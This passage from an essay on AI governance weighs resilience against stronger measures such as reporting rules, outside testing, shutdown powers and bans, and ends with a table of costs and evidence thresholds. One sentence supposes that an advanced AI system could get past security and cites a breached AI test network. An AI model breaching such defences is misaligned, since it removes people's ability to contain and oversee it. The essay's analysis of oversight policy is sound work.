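Resilience is the best choice if the risk is 1% and only slightly worse than A if it is 0.01%, but at 5% it saves 310 fewer lives than C. Someone who thinks the risk is high can therefore agree that resilience is useful and still call it far too weak. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, oliviahelens argues that governance and technical work on alignment are extremely urgent because AI may be very different from ordinary technology.

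Resilience might also work less well when people need it most. Security that keeps out most criminals may not stop an advanced AI system, and the breach of the UK AI Security Institute's hardened test network is a reason to doubt that defences that work against today's attackers will keep working.

Kapoor and colleagues include alignment among the defences, so they don't propose relying on resilience alone. They could also reply that a high risk doesn't make stronger measures effective. If capable models remain widely available, restricting a few companies will remove little of the danger, and L will be small however high p is. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether governments can control the spread of such models, which more forecasts of catastrophe won't settle.

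A government can start by building resilience and setting up reporting, and decide in advance which findings would trigger more burdensome measures. It can also create an emergency power, such as the power to shut down a model, before it has enough evidence to use it. Apart from the risk of abuse, such a power does little harm until it is used, but an actual shutdown could disrupt hospitals and businesses that depend on the model.

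| Action | Main cost if the danger is small | Evidence to require first |
|---|---|---|
| Make companies report incidents and publish safety plans | Paperwork | A plausible route to serious harm, and reports that officials will check |
| Make chatbots direct suicidal users to a crisis line | Some unhelpful interruptions | Credible cases of harm, even if the chatbot's role is uncertain |
| Improve security at hospitals and power grids | Money, partly recovered through fewer ordinary attacks | Proof that the security stops present attacks |
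| Correct a biased algorithm | Redesign and testing | A measured bias, and a test showing that the correction reduces it |
| Require outside tests before release | Fees and delays | Signs of dangerous capabilities, and tests that can detect them |
| Create an emergency shutdown power | Possible abuse | Near misses or test results that make an emergency realistic |
| Shut down a particular model | Lost services | Specific evidence against that model, though an emergency may leave no time for proof |
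| Ban a type of AI system | Lost benefits, and possibly a worse replacement | A probability above C/L, and good evidence that the ban would remove much of the harm |
| Halt advanced AI worldwide | Delayed cures and growth, and more state power | Strong evidence of an extreme danger, that the halt would reduce it, and that rivals would comply |
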